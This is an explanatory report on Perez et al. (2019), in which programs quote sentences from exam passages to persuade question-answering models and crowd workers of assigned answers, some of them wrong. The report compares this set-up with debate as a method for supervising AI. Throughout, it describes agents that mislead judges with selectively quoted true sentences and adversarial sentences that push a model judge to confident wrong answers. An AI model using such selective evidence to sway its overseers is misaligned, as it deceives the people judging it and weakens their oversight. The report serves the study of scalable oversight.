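# Finding Evidence by Learning to Convince a Question-Answering Model: Perez et al. (2019) and AI Safety via Debate

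## What does the system do, and what was it built for?

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) describes programs that quote sentences from a text to persuade a question-answering model of an assigned answer, right or wrong. Six researchers at New York University and Facebook AI Research built the programs and tested them on school reading exams, with both models and people as judges. The task comes from research on machine reading, but the set-up also resembles debate, a proposal from AI safety research for supervising AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

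In multiple-choice passage question answering, a model reads a short text and a question about it, then has to pick the correct answer from a few candidates. Researchers use the task to measure reading comprehension and often take the questions from real exams. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), a collection of English exams for Chinese pupils, includes a sample passage about a girl called Alice who hands a letter back to the mailman. She tells him that she cannot afford the postage, which the receiver had to pay at that time. Later she explains that she had already learned the news from signs on the envelope. The question is why she returned the letter. The correct answer is that she already knew what was in it, but a reader who saw only the sentence "I don't have enough money to pay it" would probably choose the option that she had no money.

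Debate is instead meant to help a person supervise an AI system on questions that the person cannot answer unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system does well only by winning. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, because the opponent can expose the flaw in any lie. Irving and his co-authors called the claim an empirical matter and tested it on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while an image classifier acted as judge and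 saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit announced in advance. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the programs took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images.

Perez and colleagues said they aimed to find the strongest evidence in a passage for any given answer, and then to use that evidence to help people and models answer questions. They cited work on interpreting neural networks as their inspiration and did not present the system as a safety method. Their survey of related work has two sentences on debate, which note that evidence extraction "can be viewed as a form of debate", and they thank Irving, among others, for conversations and feedback. Perez was more interested in debate than the paper suggests. *Ethan Perez*, a profile by the careers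 organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that proposals for debate before a human judge had particularly inspired him before his doctorate. In *Making AI Safe through Debate*, a Towards Data Science podcast from March 2021, he recalled coming across debate while looking for methods that could take AI past human ability instead of imitating it. He was later the last author of a debate experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024).

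Debaters in the 2018 proposal choose their own answers and may agree with each other. Perez and colleagues instead gave each answer option its own *evidence agent*, a program whose only job is to make the judge choose that option. On a question with four options, three agents therefore support wrong answers. The agents can only quote text, not write their own. This setup most closely resembles the digit experiment, in which one program also had the role of liar and could select true fragments but not invent false ones.

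### Questions with more than one defensible answer

An evidence agent for a wrong answer needs text to quote in its support, and some reading tests don't provide it. In SQuAD, a popular dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, each answer is copied from the article. When Perez and colleagues tried SQuAD in preliminary experiments, their agents learned to persuade the judge only when they supported the correct answer. To explain this, they cite Sugawara and colleagues, who found that 5–20% of questions in datasets of this kind have only one candidate answer of the right type. For example, if a passage contains a single date, a question that begins with "when" has one possible answer. This is at best part of the explanation, since at least 80% of the questions have more than one candidate. The paper gives no figures from the SQuAD trial.

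School exams suit the purpose better because teachers write the wrong options to be tempting. RACE holds 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages, which include news, stories and advertisements, and each question has four options. The second dataset, by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *DREAM*, consists of 10,197 questions on 6,444 dialogues, also from English exams for Chinese learners, with three options each. (Perez and colleagues describe the datasets as having 100,000 and 10,000 passages, but those are the numbers of questions.)

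Neither dataset fits perfectly. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 85% of DREAM questions need information from more than one sentence, so a single quotation can seldom prove the right answer. Lai and colleagues estimate the share for RACE at about 26%. Some wrong options are also impossible to defend. One RACE question asks which of four statements about deserts is not true, and one of them is "there aren't any living things in the deserts". The judge correctly picked that option whichever sentence an agent showed it, because the absolute wording gave the answer away.

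### How an agent chooses its sentences

Write $S$ for the sentences of the passage, $Q$ for the question and $A$ for the list of $n$ answer options. The *judge* is a question-answering model that gives each option $i$ a probability, $p(i \mid S, Q, A)$. The agent for option $i$ looks for a subset of the sentences, $E(i)$, that would make this probability as high as possible if the judge read the subset in place of the passage:

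$$E(i) = \underset{E \subseteq S}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(i \mid E, Q, A)$$

Solving this exactly would require running the judge on every subset of the passage's sentences, and a passage of $m$ sentences has $2^m$ subsets. An 18-sentence passage, about the average length of the RACE passages in the tests with people, would require 262,144 runs for one answer to one question. A 30-sentence passage would require over a billion.

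So the agents choose greedily, one sentence at a time. At step $t$ the agent takes the sentence that helps most when added to those it already has:

$$e_{i,t} = \underset{1 \le e' \le m}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(i \mid \{S(e')\} \cup E(i,t-1), Q, A)$$

Here $E(i,0)$ is empty, and the judge always reads the chosen sentences in their original order. Each step now takes at most $m$ runs of the judge. An agent may also choose the same sentence again, which leaves its evidence unchanged, so it can avoid adding a new sentence when every option would weaken its case.

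An agent that chooses sentences greedily, one at a time, can miss the best combination. In an invented example, a passage has three sentences and the agent may quote two. The assigned answer's probability is 0.50 with sentence 1 alone, 0.40 with sentence 2 and 0.35 with sentence 3, so the agent takes sentence 1. Adding sentence 2 would raise the probability to 0.55 and adding sentence 3 would raise it to 0.60, so the agent adds sentence 3. Sentences 2 and 3 together would have given 0.80, perhaps because one names a man and the other tells what "he" did, but the agent never tries that pair because it has already chosen sentence 1. This problem doesn't arise when an agent may quote only one sentence, as in the paper's tests of evidence for a single answer, because trying every sentence then finds the best choice.

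In that basic version each agent ignores the others. Perez and colleagues also let the agents compete, in two formats. In the *free-for-all*, all $n$ agents add sentences to one shared pool, and each agent takes account of what everyone has put there so far:

$$e_{i,t} = \underset{1 \le e' \le m}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(i \mid \{S(e')\} \cup E(*,t-1), Q, A), \qquad E(*,t-1) = \bigcup_{j=1}^{n} E(j,t-1)$$

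The agents choose sentences at the same time, and if two choose the same one, the pool keeps a single copy. The pool is empty at the first step, so each agent starts with the sentence it would have picked alone and can respond to a rival's evidence only from the second step on.

In the *round robin*, the agents meet in pairs. Each pair builds a small pool in the same manner, the judge reads it, and the final score of an answer is its average probability over the rounds in which its own agent took part:

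$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} p(i \mid E(i) \cup E(j), Q, A)$$

With four options there are six pairings, and each agent plays three. A three-option example, again with invented numbers, needs only three rounds:

| Agents supplying evidence | Judge's probability for A | for B | for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

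Answer A's score is the average of 0.50 and 0.60, or 0.55. B scores 0.475 and C scores 0.325, so A wins. The judge considers all three options in every round, but the formula leaves out the 0.10 given to the option with no agent in that round. The scores therefore need not add up to one (here they add up to 1.35), and only their order matters. The authors used the round robin with a model as judge, because it gave higher accuracy in early trials, and the free-for-all with human judges.

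### The judges

Perez and colleagues wanted judges that work in different ways, partly to see whether evidence chosen for one would also persuade another. Every judge computes a score $L(i)$ for each option, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{L(i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{L(j)}}$$

The simplest judges measure word overlap. TFIDF counts the words in two texts, gives rare words more weight, and calculates how similar the resulting lists are. One TFIDF judge compares the passage with each answer, and another compares it with the question and answer together. The fastText judge also compares the passage with each answer, but it represents each text as the average of its word vectors, lists of 300 numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. Only the remaining two judges, BERT base and BERT large, learn from exam answers. BERT is a neural language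 model that its makers trained on a large body of text, and Perez and colleagues trained both versions further on the exam questions. BERT base has 12 layers and BERT large has 24. Each takes the passage, the question and one option together as input and scores that option.

With the full passage in view, the judges answered this share of test questions correctly:

| Judge | RACE (%) | DREAM (%) |
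|---|---|---|
| Estimated human ceiling | 94.5 | 98.6 |
| BERT large | 69.4 | 64.9 |
| BERT base | 65.4 | 61.0 |
| TFIDF, passage against question and answer | 32.6 | 44.4 |
| TFIDF, passage against answer | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| fastText, passage against answer | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 33.3 |

These judges are weak. fastText beats guessing on RACE by about five percentage points, and BERT large gets three in ten RACE questions wrong. An agent "convinces" a word-overlap judge only by finding the sentence most similar to its assigned answer. It ignores the rival options because it maximises the raw score $L(i)$ rather than the probability, so it can choose a sentence that resembles two options equally well.

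### Search agents and learned agents

A *search agent* applies the greedy rule by showing the judge each sentence in turn, together with the evidence chosen so far, and keeping the one that works best. It needs access to the judge every time it runs.

A *learned agent* predicts the judge's response without querying the judge at run time. The agent is a BERT base model trained to imitate the BERT base judge, which takes less compute to run than the other BERT judge. It assigns a number to every sentence in the passage. A single network handles all the answers, with an extra input that specifies which one to support. Perez and colleagues trained three versions, which differ in what the numbers represent. For the invented passage from before, suppose the judge gives the assigned answer a probability of 0.30 when it is shown no sentences.

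- One version predicts the search agent's choice, in this case sentence 1.
- The $p(i)$ version predicts the judge's probability after each sentence: 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35.
- The $\Delta p(i)$ version predicts how far each sentence moves that probability: 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

For the first sentence quoted, the same sentence ranks highest under all three targets, because the search agent picks the sentence with the highest probability and each sentence's change is its probability minus 0.30. If the learned agents predicted perfectly, they would all quote the same sentence as the search agent, so any difference between them comes from prediction errors.

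The authors trained the agents only on the judge's outputs for single sentences, and reused the agents' first-step predictions at every later step. This let them compute all the training targets beforehand instead of running the judge throughout training. But it also means a learned agent rates the sentences once and keeps those ratings, regardless of what it or a rival has quoted since. So in the free-for-all and the round robin, only search agents respond to one another.

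Training a learned agent requires no answer key. The judge must first be trained on labelled questions, but its probabilities then serve as the agent's training targets, and they can be computed for any option of any question. A judge trained on few labelled examples can therefore be used to train agents on a much larger unlabelled set. In one experiment, Perez and colleagues trained the judge on roughly a tenth of RACE and the agents on all of it. The agents learn what persuades the judge, including where the judge is wrong.

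The authors saw a possible advantage in training agents to predict which sentences would sway the judge, rather than searching for them. A search agent will find any sentence that sways the judge, even if it does so for no good reason. For example, the correct answer to a RACE question about the former name of Yueyang Tower in China is South Tower. Search agents found sentences that made the judge choose the names of two neighbouring pavilions instead, although neither sentence supported the answer it led to. Quirks like these are hard to predict, so a learned agent should exploit fewer of them and choose more sentences whose effect follows a pattern. If human readers respond to the same pattern, the learned agent's quotations should persuade people more often than the search agent's.

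## Does evidence chosen to convince a model also convince people?

Perez and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They took 100 test questions from each dataset and had each agent quote one sentence from the passage in support of each answer option. A worker saw that sentence with the question and all the options, but not the rest of the passage, and chose an answer. Five workers answered for each question and supported option, which makes 2,000 answers per agent on RACE and 1,500 on DREAM. An agent's score is the share of those answers that matched the option it was supporting. Workers could earn a bonus for being more accurate than average, so they had a reason to look for the right answer instead of following the sentence. For comparison, three people picked the sentence they thought was strongest for each option.

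The best agents chose persuasive sentences about as well as people did. On RACE, the best was the learned agent that predicts the judge's probability for the assigned answer, the $p(i)$ version. Workers chose its assigned answer 42.0% of the time when shown its sentences, and 41.6% of the time when shown sentences that people had picked. On DREAM, the same agent scored 50.0% and the human-picked sentences 50.7%. The best agent there, a search agent querying BERT large, reached 52.3%. (The paper's text gives 50.5% as the top of the DREAM range, but the results table has 52.3%.)

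With no sentence shown, the scores are 25% on RACE and 33.3% on DREAM. Each worker picks one option and every option counts as some agent's answer, so the average has to be one in four or one in three, whether the workers guess or answer well.

### Right and wrong answers

Perez and colleagues report that every agent supports right answers more easily than wrong ones. With the best RACE agent, workers chose the supported answer 74.6% of the time when it was right and 31.1% when it was wrong. But most of this gap existed before workers saw any evidence. Workers who saw only the question and the options picked the right answer 52.5% of the time, more than twice the rate of guessing, and each wrong option 15.8% of the time on average. Compared with this *answer-only baseline*, the rate at which a judge picks an answer without any passage text, the quoted sentence added 22 percentage points for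 right answers and 15 for wrong ones, nearly doubling the rate for wrong ones.

Percentage points are a poor way to compare gains from such different starting points, because a rate that is already high has less room to rise. Log-odds avoid the problem. The odds of an answer are the probability that a worker picks it divided by the probability that the worker doesn't, and under Bayes' rule a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. In logarithms it adds a fixed amount, the push:

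$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} + \text{push}$$

For right answers on RACE, the best agent's sentences raised the odds of the answer being chosen from 1.11 to 2.94, an increase of 0.98 in log-odds. For wrong answers, they raised the odds from 0.19 to 0.45, an increase of 0.88. Perez and colleagues give only percentages, so the log-odds increases in brackets below were calculated from their figures for this report.

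| Who or what chose the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence shown | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| People | 75.1% (+1.00) | 30.4% (+0.84) | 84.9% (+2.00) | 33.5% (+0.24) |
| Learned agent, $p(i)$ | 74.6% (+0.98) | 31.1% (+0.88) | 77.3% (+1.49) | 36.3% (+0.36) |
| Search agent, BERT base | 68.4% (+0.67) | 28.4% (+0.75) | 82.5% (+1.82) | 34.6% (+0.29) |
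| Search agent, BERT large | 71.0% (+0.80) | 29.9% (+0.82) | 79.4% (+1.62) | 38.7% (+0.46) |
| Search agent, fastText | 74.2% (+0.96) | 24.7% (+0.56) | 75.6% (+1.40) | 24.5% (−0.20) |

On RACE, sentences chosen to support wrong answers swayed people about as much as sentences chosen to support right ones. Sentences from the two BERT search agents were slightly more persuasive for wrong answers, but with 100 questions, differences this small are well within sampling noise. Sentences from the fastText agent, which only looks for similar words, were more persuasive for right answers. Compared with the word-overlap agents, the agents built on BERT chose sentences that were about as persuasive for right answers and more persuasive for wrong ones, so better selection mostly increased support for wrong answers on this dataset.

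One RACE passage shows how a true quotation can do this. It states that carelessness causes many big fires, then mentions lighted cigarettes thrown from car windows, broken bottles on dry grass and hay that catches fire by itself. The question is what causes many big fires, and the options are cigarettes, the fires themselves, dry grass and people's carelessness. Workers who saw only one agent's sentence chose that agent's answer, whichever of the four it was.

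The result differs on DREAM. The $p(i)$ agent pushed right answers by 1.49 and wrong ones by only 0.36. That gap is too large to be chance, and it would still be more than twice its standard error if the five answers to each question counted as one. People who looked for sentences supporting wrong answers did even worse, with a push of 0.24, so the weak case for wrong answers is not due to the agents. The dialogues probably contain little that anyone could quote for a wrong answer. They are also shorter, averaging 12.2 sentences in this test against 18.2 on RACE.

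Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in a game where an opponent can reply. The RACE result doesn't refute this, because nobody replies here. It shows that right answers have no reliable advantage when the judge hears only one side, and that their high score on RACE came largely from what the workers could already guess. If people had initially chosen each RACE option 25% of the time, and the evidence had shifted their choices by the same amounts, they would have chosen the supported answer about 47% of the time when it was right and 44% when it was wrong. This dependence on prior guesses is awkward for any plan to supervise AI on questions the judge can't answer unaided.

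A more recent experiment found that an argument for a single answer can help wrong answers more than right ones. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 commonsense multiple-choice questions from two datasets. For each question, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote one argument for the right answer and another for a wrong answer. Five people rated the plausibility of each answer from 1 to 5 after reading the argument for it. Compared with ratings made without an argument, the arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one dataset and 0.45 on the other, but lowered those of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Language models given the same task rated both kinds of answer higher after reading the arguments, wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points and right answers by 0.25 to 0.42.

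People already rated right answers above 4, which left less room for those ratings to rise but doesn't explain why they fell. Palta and colleagues suggest that an argument for something obvious makes readers doubt that it is obvious. Some of the drop may also come from a difference in raters, since the ratings without arguments were collected from other people in an earlier study. Even so, the rise for wrong answers agrees with the RACE result, and here people were judging everyday situations that they could have assessed for themselves.

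### Do the same sentences persuade other models?

Evidence *transfers* when it is chosen for one judge but also persuades another. Perez and colleagues measured transfer between models on the whole RACE test set, again with one sentence per answer. The learned agents that predict $p(i)$ or $\Delta p(i)$ persuaded judges they had not trained on more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% without evidence. Every agent exceeded 25% with every judge, but each did best with the judge it was built to persuade, especially the search agents. Judges of similar design tended to respond to the same evidence. The results on DREAM followed the same pattern.

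Perez et al. (2019) fairly conclude that the agents find general structure in the task and not just the quirks of a single model, but that structure may be shallow. Three of the five judges rely on word overlap, and an agent trained on BERT base can persuade them only by quoting sentences that resemble its assigned answer. The results with people partly fit this reading. The $p(i)$ agent did best on questions that people can answer by matching words, at 47.0%, and worst on ambiguous questions, at 34.3%.

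### Why did predicting the judge work better than searching it?

On RACE, the search agent that queried BERT base as its judge persuaded people 38.4% of the time. The three learned agents, which predict that judge's responses instead of querying it, persuaded people 40.0%, 41.1% and 42.0% of the time. This seems odd at first, because the search agent identifies exactly which sentence sways the judge most, while the learned agents have to estimate it.

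Perez and colleagues' explanation is that some of the sentences that most influence the judge are not evidence. In the question about Yueyang Tower, two of the wrong options are the names of pavilions, Xianmei and Sanzui. The passage mentions them only as buildings a visitor sees after stepping out of a door, and nothing suggests that the tower ever had either name. (The third wrong option, Baling Tower, is more plausible because the passage gives Baling Jun as the ancient name of the city.) The sentences that made the judge choose the pavilions are adversarial examples, inputs that change a model's output for reasons a person wouldn't recognise.

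A judge model can be highly confident in a wrong answer. In one DREAM dialogue, two people discuss how machines and humans might change over the next fifty years, and the question asks what they are talking about. For each of the three options, a search agent found a sentence that made the judge, BERT large, more than 99% confident in that option.

Two results in an appendix support the idea that learned agents exploit fewer of these quirks. Learned agents were more likely to pick the same sentence as the search agent when that sentence had a large effect on the judge, whichever of the three targets they had trained on. The more strongly a sentence convinced the judge, the more often it also convinced people. Learned agents are therefore most accurate on the sentences that people tend to find convincing.

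However, the size of the effect can't by itself separate good evidence from bad, because the irrelevant sentences about Yueyang Tower also had a large enough effect to change the judge's answer. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would compare how often the two kinds of agent persuaded people, using only the questions where they quoted different sentences. On DREAM, the learned agents scored between 48.2% and 50.0%, below the search agent's 50.5%. Perez and colleagues think this is because DREAM has 14 times less training data.

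### Where models and people respond differently

All the sentences in an exam passage come from the same text, so the reader never has to decide which source to trust. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how language models respond when sources disagree. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages on each side. A language model read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and the researchers counted how often its answer agreed with each paragraph. They then edited the paragraphs and counted again.

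Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made a paragraph win substantially more often. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made no difference or made it win less often. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore features that matter to people. However, they based their claims about people on older studies of how people judge websites, and did not show their own paragraphs to anyone. Their result may help explain why the 2019 evidence convinced both models and people, since sentences within a single passage differ mostly in how relevant they are to the answer. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, but the ratings were only weakly related to which paragraphs changed the models' answers. Search agents avoid that problem because they measure the judge's answers directly.

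The source of a claim does influence newer models, at least in some settings. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that the same suggested answer shifted models' answers much more when the prompt attributed it to human experts than to friends or other models, whether or not the suggestion was correct. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), however, authorship labels affected people's ratings more than models'. The study had 505 people rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Comments containing a fallacy averaged 2.40 without a label and 3.35 when labelled as human-written. Three language models, including GPT-5.2, gave similar ratings whatever the label.

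*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) also found that models prefer relevance, this time by comparing their judgements with real changes of mind. It used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change the poster's view, across 3,016 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful reply. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time. Their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people, so if evidence convinces several models, that is weak evidence that it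 will convince people too.

A model's low agreement with people means less if people also disagree with each other, and Chen and colleagues did not test how well another person would have predicted the posters' reactions. In Suttle and Lillis (2026), *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Their kappa was 0.116, no higher than many of the models scored on Reddit. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that pairs of people agreed on which of two general arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time, while a language model matched the majority 72% of the time.

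Models seem to match an average reader's judgments better than any particular reader's. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human raters of debate speeches as well as the raters agreed with each other. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) found that models reproduced the overall human pattern but matched people poorly on individual arguments. Models and people can differ even on average. In Suttle and Lillis, both law graduates and all the model judges rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, but the models consistently found GPT-4o's the least persuasive, and neither graduate did.

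Models and people agree much more closely on the kind of text that Perez and colleagues used. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) compares the sentences that models and experts select as the evidence needed to answer a question about a passage. Experts also selected about 86% of the sentences that one model, Gemma2-27B, picked, and the model found about 78% of the sentences that the experts selected. When it made mistakes, the model usually picked too few sentences, often only one, when the experts thought a reader needed more.

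## Does seeing evidence for every answer help a judge find the right one?

In the earlier tests, a single sentence could lead people to a wrong answer, but nobody saw what the other agents had found. Perez and colleagues expected people to do better when they saw all the evidence, because the agents supported right answers more easily than wrong ones. They tested this on 100 questions from each dataset, using the free-for-all, in which all the agents add to one pool. Each agent chose one sentence, and workers read the pooled sentences in the order of the passage, without the rest of the text. Five workers answered each question.

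With sentences from the best type of agent, workers answered 73.2% of RACE questions correctly, against 82.3% for workers who read the whole passage. On DREAM the figures were 83.8% and 93.0%. The workers had read about a fifth of the text, on average 3.3 of 18.2 sentences on RACE and 2.4 of 12.2 on DREAM. (Four agents could have supplied four sentences and three agents three, so agents for different answers must often have picked the same one.)

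Perez and colleagues describe this as keeping 90% of full-passage accuracy. The ratio is correct, but it counts answers that workers could have got right without the evidence. The answer-only baseline was 52.5% on RACE and 43.3% on DREAM. On RACE, reading the full passage added 29.8 percentage points, and reading the agents' sentences added 20.7, or 69% as much. On DREAM, the agents' sentences added 81% as much as the passage did. These are still good results, since workers read only a fifth of the text.

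### The big fires question

The question that begins "Many big fires are caused..." shows how seeing evidence for every answer can help. Any one agent's sentence alone led workers to choose that agent's answer, but workers who read all four together chose carelessness, the correct answer. The sentence about cigarettes looks weaker next to the one about carelessness, because it describes only what can start a fire, while the other is about what causes many big ones. Throwing a lighted cigarette out of a car is also itself careless. The sentence about fires that start on their own begins with "Sometimes, though", which marks it as an exception.

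A model can benefit in the same way. Irrelevant sentences had misled the judge model on the question about Yueyang Tower, but it answered correctly when it read all four agents' sentences together. Perez and colleagues suggest that it could then weigh the misleading sentences against a valid one.

These are two chosen examples, but the RACE averages show the same pattern. For the learned agent that predicts $p(i)$, each sentence pushed people towards its own answer by 0.98 in log-odds if the answer was right and 0.88 if it was wrong. If these pushes were the only effects and they added up, they would almost cancel. The odds of a correct answer would rise from 1.11 to about 1.22, an accuracy of 55%. Workers who saw that agent's sentences for all four options scored 71.6%. The calculation is rough because it treats all questions as alike, but the difference is large. People learned something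 from the set of sentences that the sum of their separate effects doesn't account for.

### Would any relevant sentences do as well?

The correct line in the fire passage repeats the question's opening words, so a program could find it without knowing the answers. For baselines that work this way, Perez and colleagues ranked sentences by similarity to the question and showed workers the top few, about as many as the agents had supplied. They also tried the first few sentences of the passage, and sentences that people selected.

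| What workers read | RACE accuracy (%) | DREAM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3 | 93.0 |
| Question and options only | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| *Sentences chosen without regard to the answers* | | |
| People's selection | 73.5 | 82.3 |
| First sentences of the passage | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| Most similar to the question, TFIDF | 69.2 | 77.5 |
| Most similar to the question, fastText | 69.7 | 79.1 |
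| *One sentence from each answer's agent* | | |
| Search, TFIDF on question and answer | 66.1 | 70.0 |
| Search, TFIDF on answer | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| Search, fastText on answer | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Search, BERT base | 69.9 | 83.8 |
| Search, BERT large | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Learned, predicting the search agent's choice | 66.5 | 80.0 |
| Learned, predicting $p(i)$ | 71.6 | 77.8 |
| Learned, predicting $\Delta p(i)$ | 65.7 | 81.5 |

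The fastText baseline is hard to beat. It scores 69.7% on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM, while the eight types of agent average 69.8% and 77.8%. Two of the five BERT-based agents fall below the baseline on RACE, and a different two do so on DREAM. The two agents that tie for first on RACE work only by matching words, and both fall below the baseline on DREAM. The best agent on DREAM, the search agent that queries BERT base, is level with the baseline on RACE. So the headline figures of 73.2% and 83.8% come from different agents, each the best of eight on its dataset.

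Some of these differences are probably noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong answers:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 73.2% and 500 answers, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points if the answers are independent. But the 500 answers cover only 100 questions, and sentences that mislead one worker will probably mislead others. If all five workers always agreed, there would be only 100 independent observations and the standard error would be 4.4 points. The true standard error is somewhere between the two, on what Miller calls a "sliding scale".

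The difference between two scores includes the error in both. The best RACE agents lead the fastText baseline by 3.5 points, or 1.2 standard errors if the answers are independent and 0.5 if workers always agree. On DREAM the lead is 4.7 points, or between 0.9 and 1.9 standard errors. Comparing the two methods question by question would give a more precise estimate, because hard questions tend to be hard under both, but the paper gives only averages. Picking the best of eight agents also inflates the lead. The advantage over seeing no text is 20 points on RACE and 40 on DREAM, which is far too large for these problems to matter.

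On DREAM, BERT base beats BERT large by almost nine points. To explain this, Perez and colleagues point to the single-sentence tests, where BERT base was better at supporting right answers and worse at supporting wrong ones. That explanation fits this pair but doesn't fit the RACE results. On RACE, the $\Delta p(i)$ agent had a slightly wider gap between right and wrong answers than BERT large (42.8 points against 41.1), but workers were less accurate with its pooled sentences (65.7% against 72.4%). Across all eight agents, the correlation between this gap and pooled accuracy is 0.13 on RACE and 0.39 on DREAM. With eight data points, neither is clearly different from zero.

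The human experiment supports the modest claim that a few relevant sentences are enough to answer most of these questions, and that assigning an agent to each answer is one way to find them. It doesn't show whether this works better than looking for words related to the question.

### Can evidence help a model with harder texts?

A model judge has a different problem, because it may be given texts unlike those it was trained on. Perez and colleagues trained a BERT base judge on easy material and tested it on harder material, first with the full passage and then with only the agents' sentences. The agents were paired in the round robin, with a limit of three to six sentences each, so the judge read at most six to twelve at a time.

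In two of the tests, the judge trained only on RACE passages of at most 12 sentences, then answered questions about passages of at least 27 sentences from RACE or DREAM. In another, it trained on middle-school exams and answered questions from high-school exams.

| What the judge read | Short to long RACE (%) | Short RACE to long DREAM (%) | Middle school to high school (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 40.2 | 38.5 | 40.2 |
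| Full passage | 44.1 | 65.0 | 50.7 |
| Random sentences | 44.7 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
| Search, TFIDF on question and answer | 48.0 | 67.3 | 50.4 |
| Search, TFIDF on answer | 47.9 | 64.6 | 51.0 |
| Search, fastText on answer | 50.2 | 64.2 | 50.8 |
| Search, BERT base | 49.6 | 68.9 | 53.0 |
| Learned, predicting $p(i)$ | 50.0 | 66.9 | 51.9 |
| Full passage, judge trained on all of RACE | 60.0 | 71.2 | 63.2 |

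The clearest gain is on long RACE passages. A judge trained on short texts scored only four points higher with the full passage than with just the question and options. The best agents' sentences raised that gain to ten points. Random sentences barely improved on the full passage, so shortening the text wasn't enough by itself. Even with the best agents' sentences, the judge stayed about ten points behind one trained on all of RACE. The fastText agent, which only matches words, did as well as any other agent.

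The BERT-based agents helped more in the other two tests. The search agent raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.9% on DREAM and from 50.7% to 53.0% on high-school exams. The high-school gain came mostly from the question types the judge had done worst on. The judge lost some accuracy on questions that need only word matching, perhaps because it had learned to answer those from a full passage. The evidence made little difference on short RACE texts, which are like the texts the judge was trained on. There, the judge scored 57.4% with the full passage and 56.7% to 57.7% with the agents' sentences.

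The size of these gains is uncertain, partly because Perez and colleagues tried several limits on the number of turns and reported the best result. They did the same for random sentences, so that comparison is reasonably fair, but the full passage has no such limit to tune. This matters most for the high-school gain of 2.3 points. On RACE's standard high-school test set of 3,498 questions, that gain would be about 1.9 standard errors under the simple formula, before any allowance for choosing the best limit.

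The other is that BERT can read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, including the question and the answer. Perez and colleagues cut off the ends of longer passages, and a passage of 30 sentences can easily be too long. The "full passage" score may therefore be low partly because some answers were in the missing text. This can't explain most of the judge's trouble with long texts, since the judge trained on all of RACE has the same limit and scores 60.0%. It doesn't seem to explain most of the agents' gain either. The learned agent is also a BERT model with a 512-token limit, so it presumably couldn't quote the missing text, yet its evidence raised the judge's score to 50.0%.

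The model tests also leave out the baseline that did so well with people, which chose sentences only by their similarity to the question. The round robin averages each answer's score over several readings, and averaging can itself improve a model's accuracy. The random-sentence test, as the paper describes it, used a single selection. So it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the competition between answers.

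### How close is this to debate?

In both designs, a judge hears from advocates of different answers and has to choose one. "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018) also depends on one side being able to expose flaws in the other's case. An agent that can only quote has few ways to do this. For example, the agent arguing for carelessness cannot tell the reader that throwing a cigarette from a car is careless, so the reader has to notice it. In some passages, a quotation can still serve as a rebuttal. If one agent quotes Alice telling the mailman that she can't afford the postage, another could quote the place where she explains the signs on the envelope.

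But an agent can do that deliberately only if it sees its rival's quotation before choosing its own. In the human test it doesn't, because all the agents choose once, at the same time. Irving and colleagues also considered simultaneous statements, but in their version each debater knows everything said in earlier rounds. The free-for-all would have the same structure if it ran for two or more rounds with search agents.

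The interface also merged the evidence sentences in passage order, so workers read something closer to a shortened passage than to arguments for rival answers. Perez and colleagues write that the pooled sentences "may serve as a summary to answer the question".

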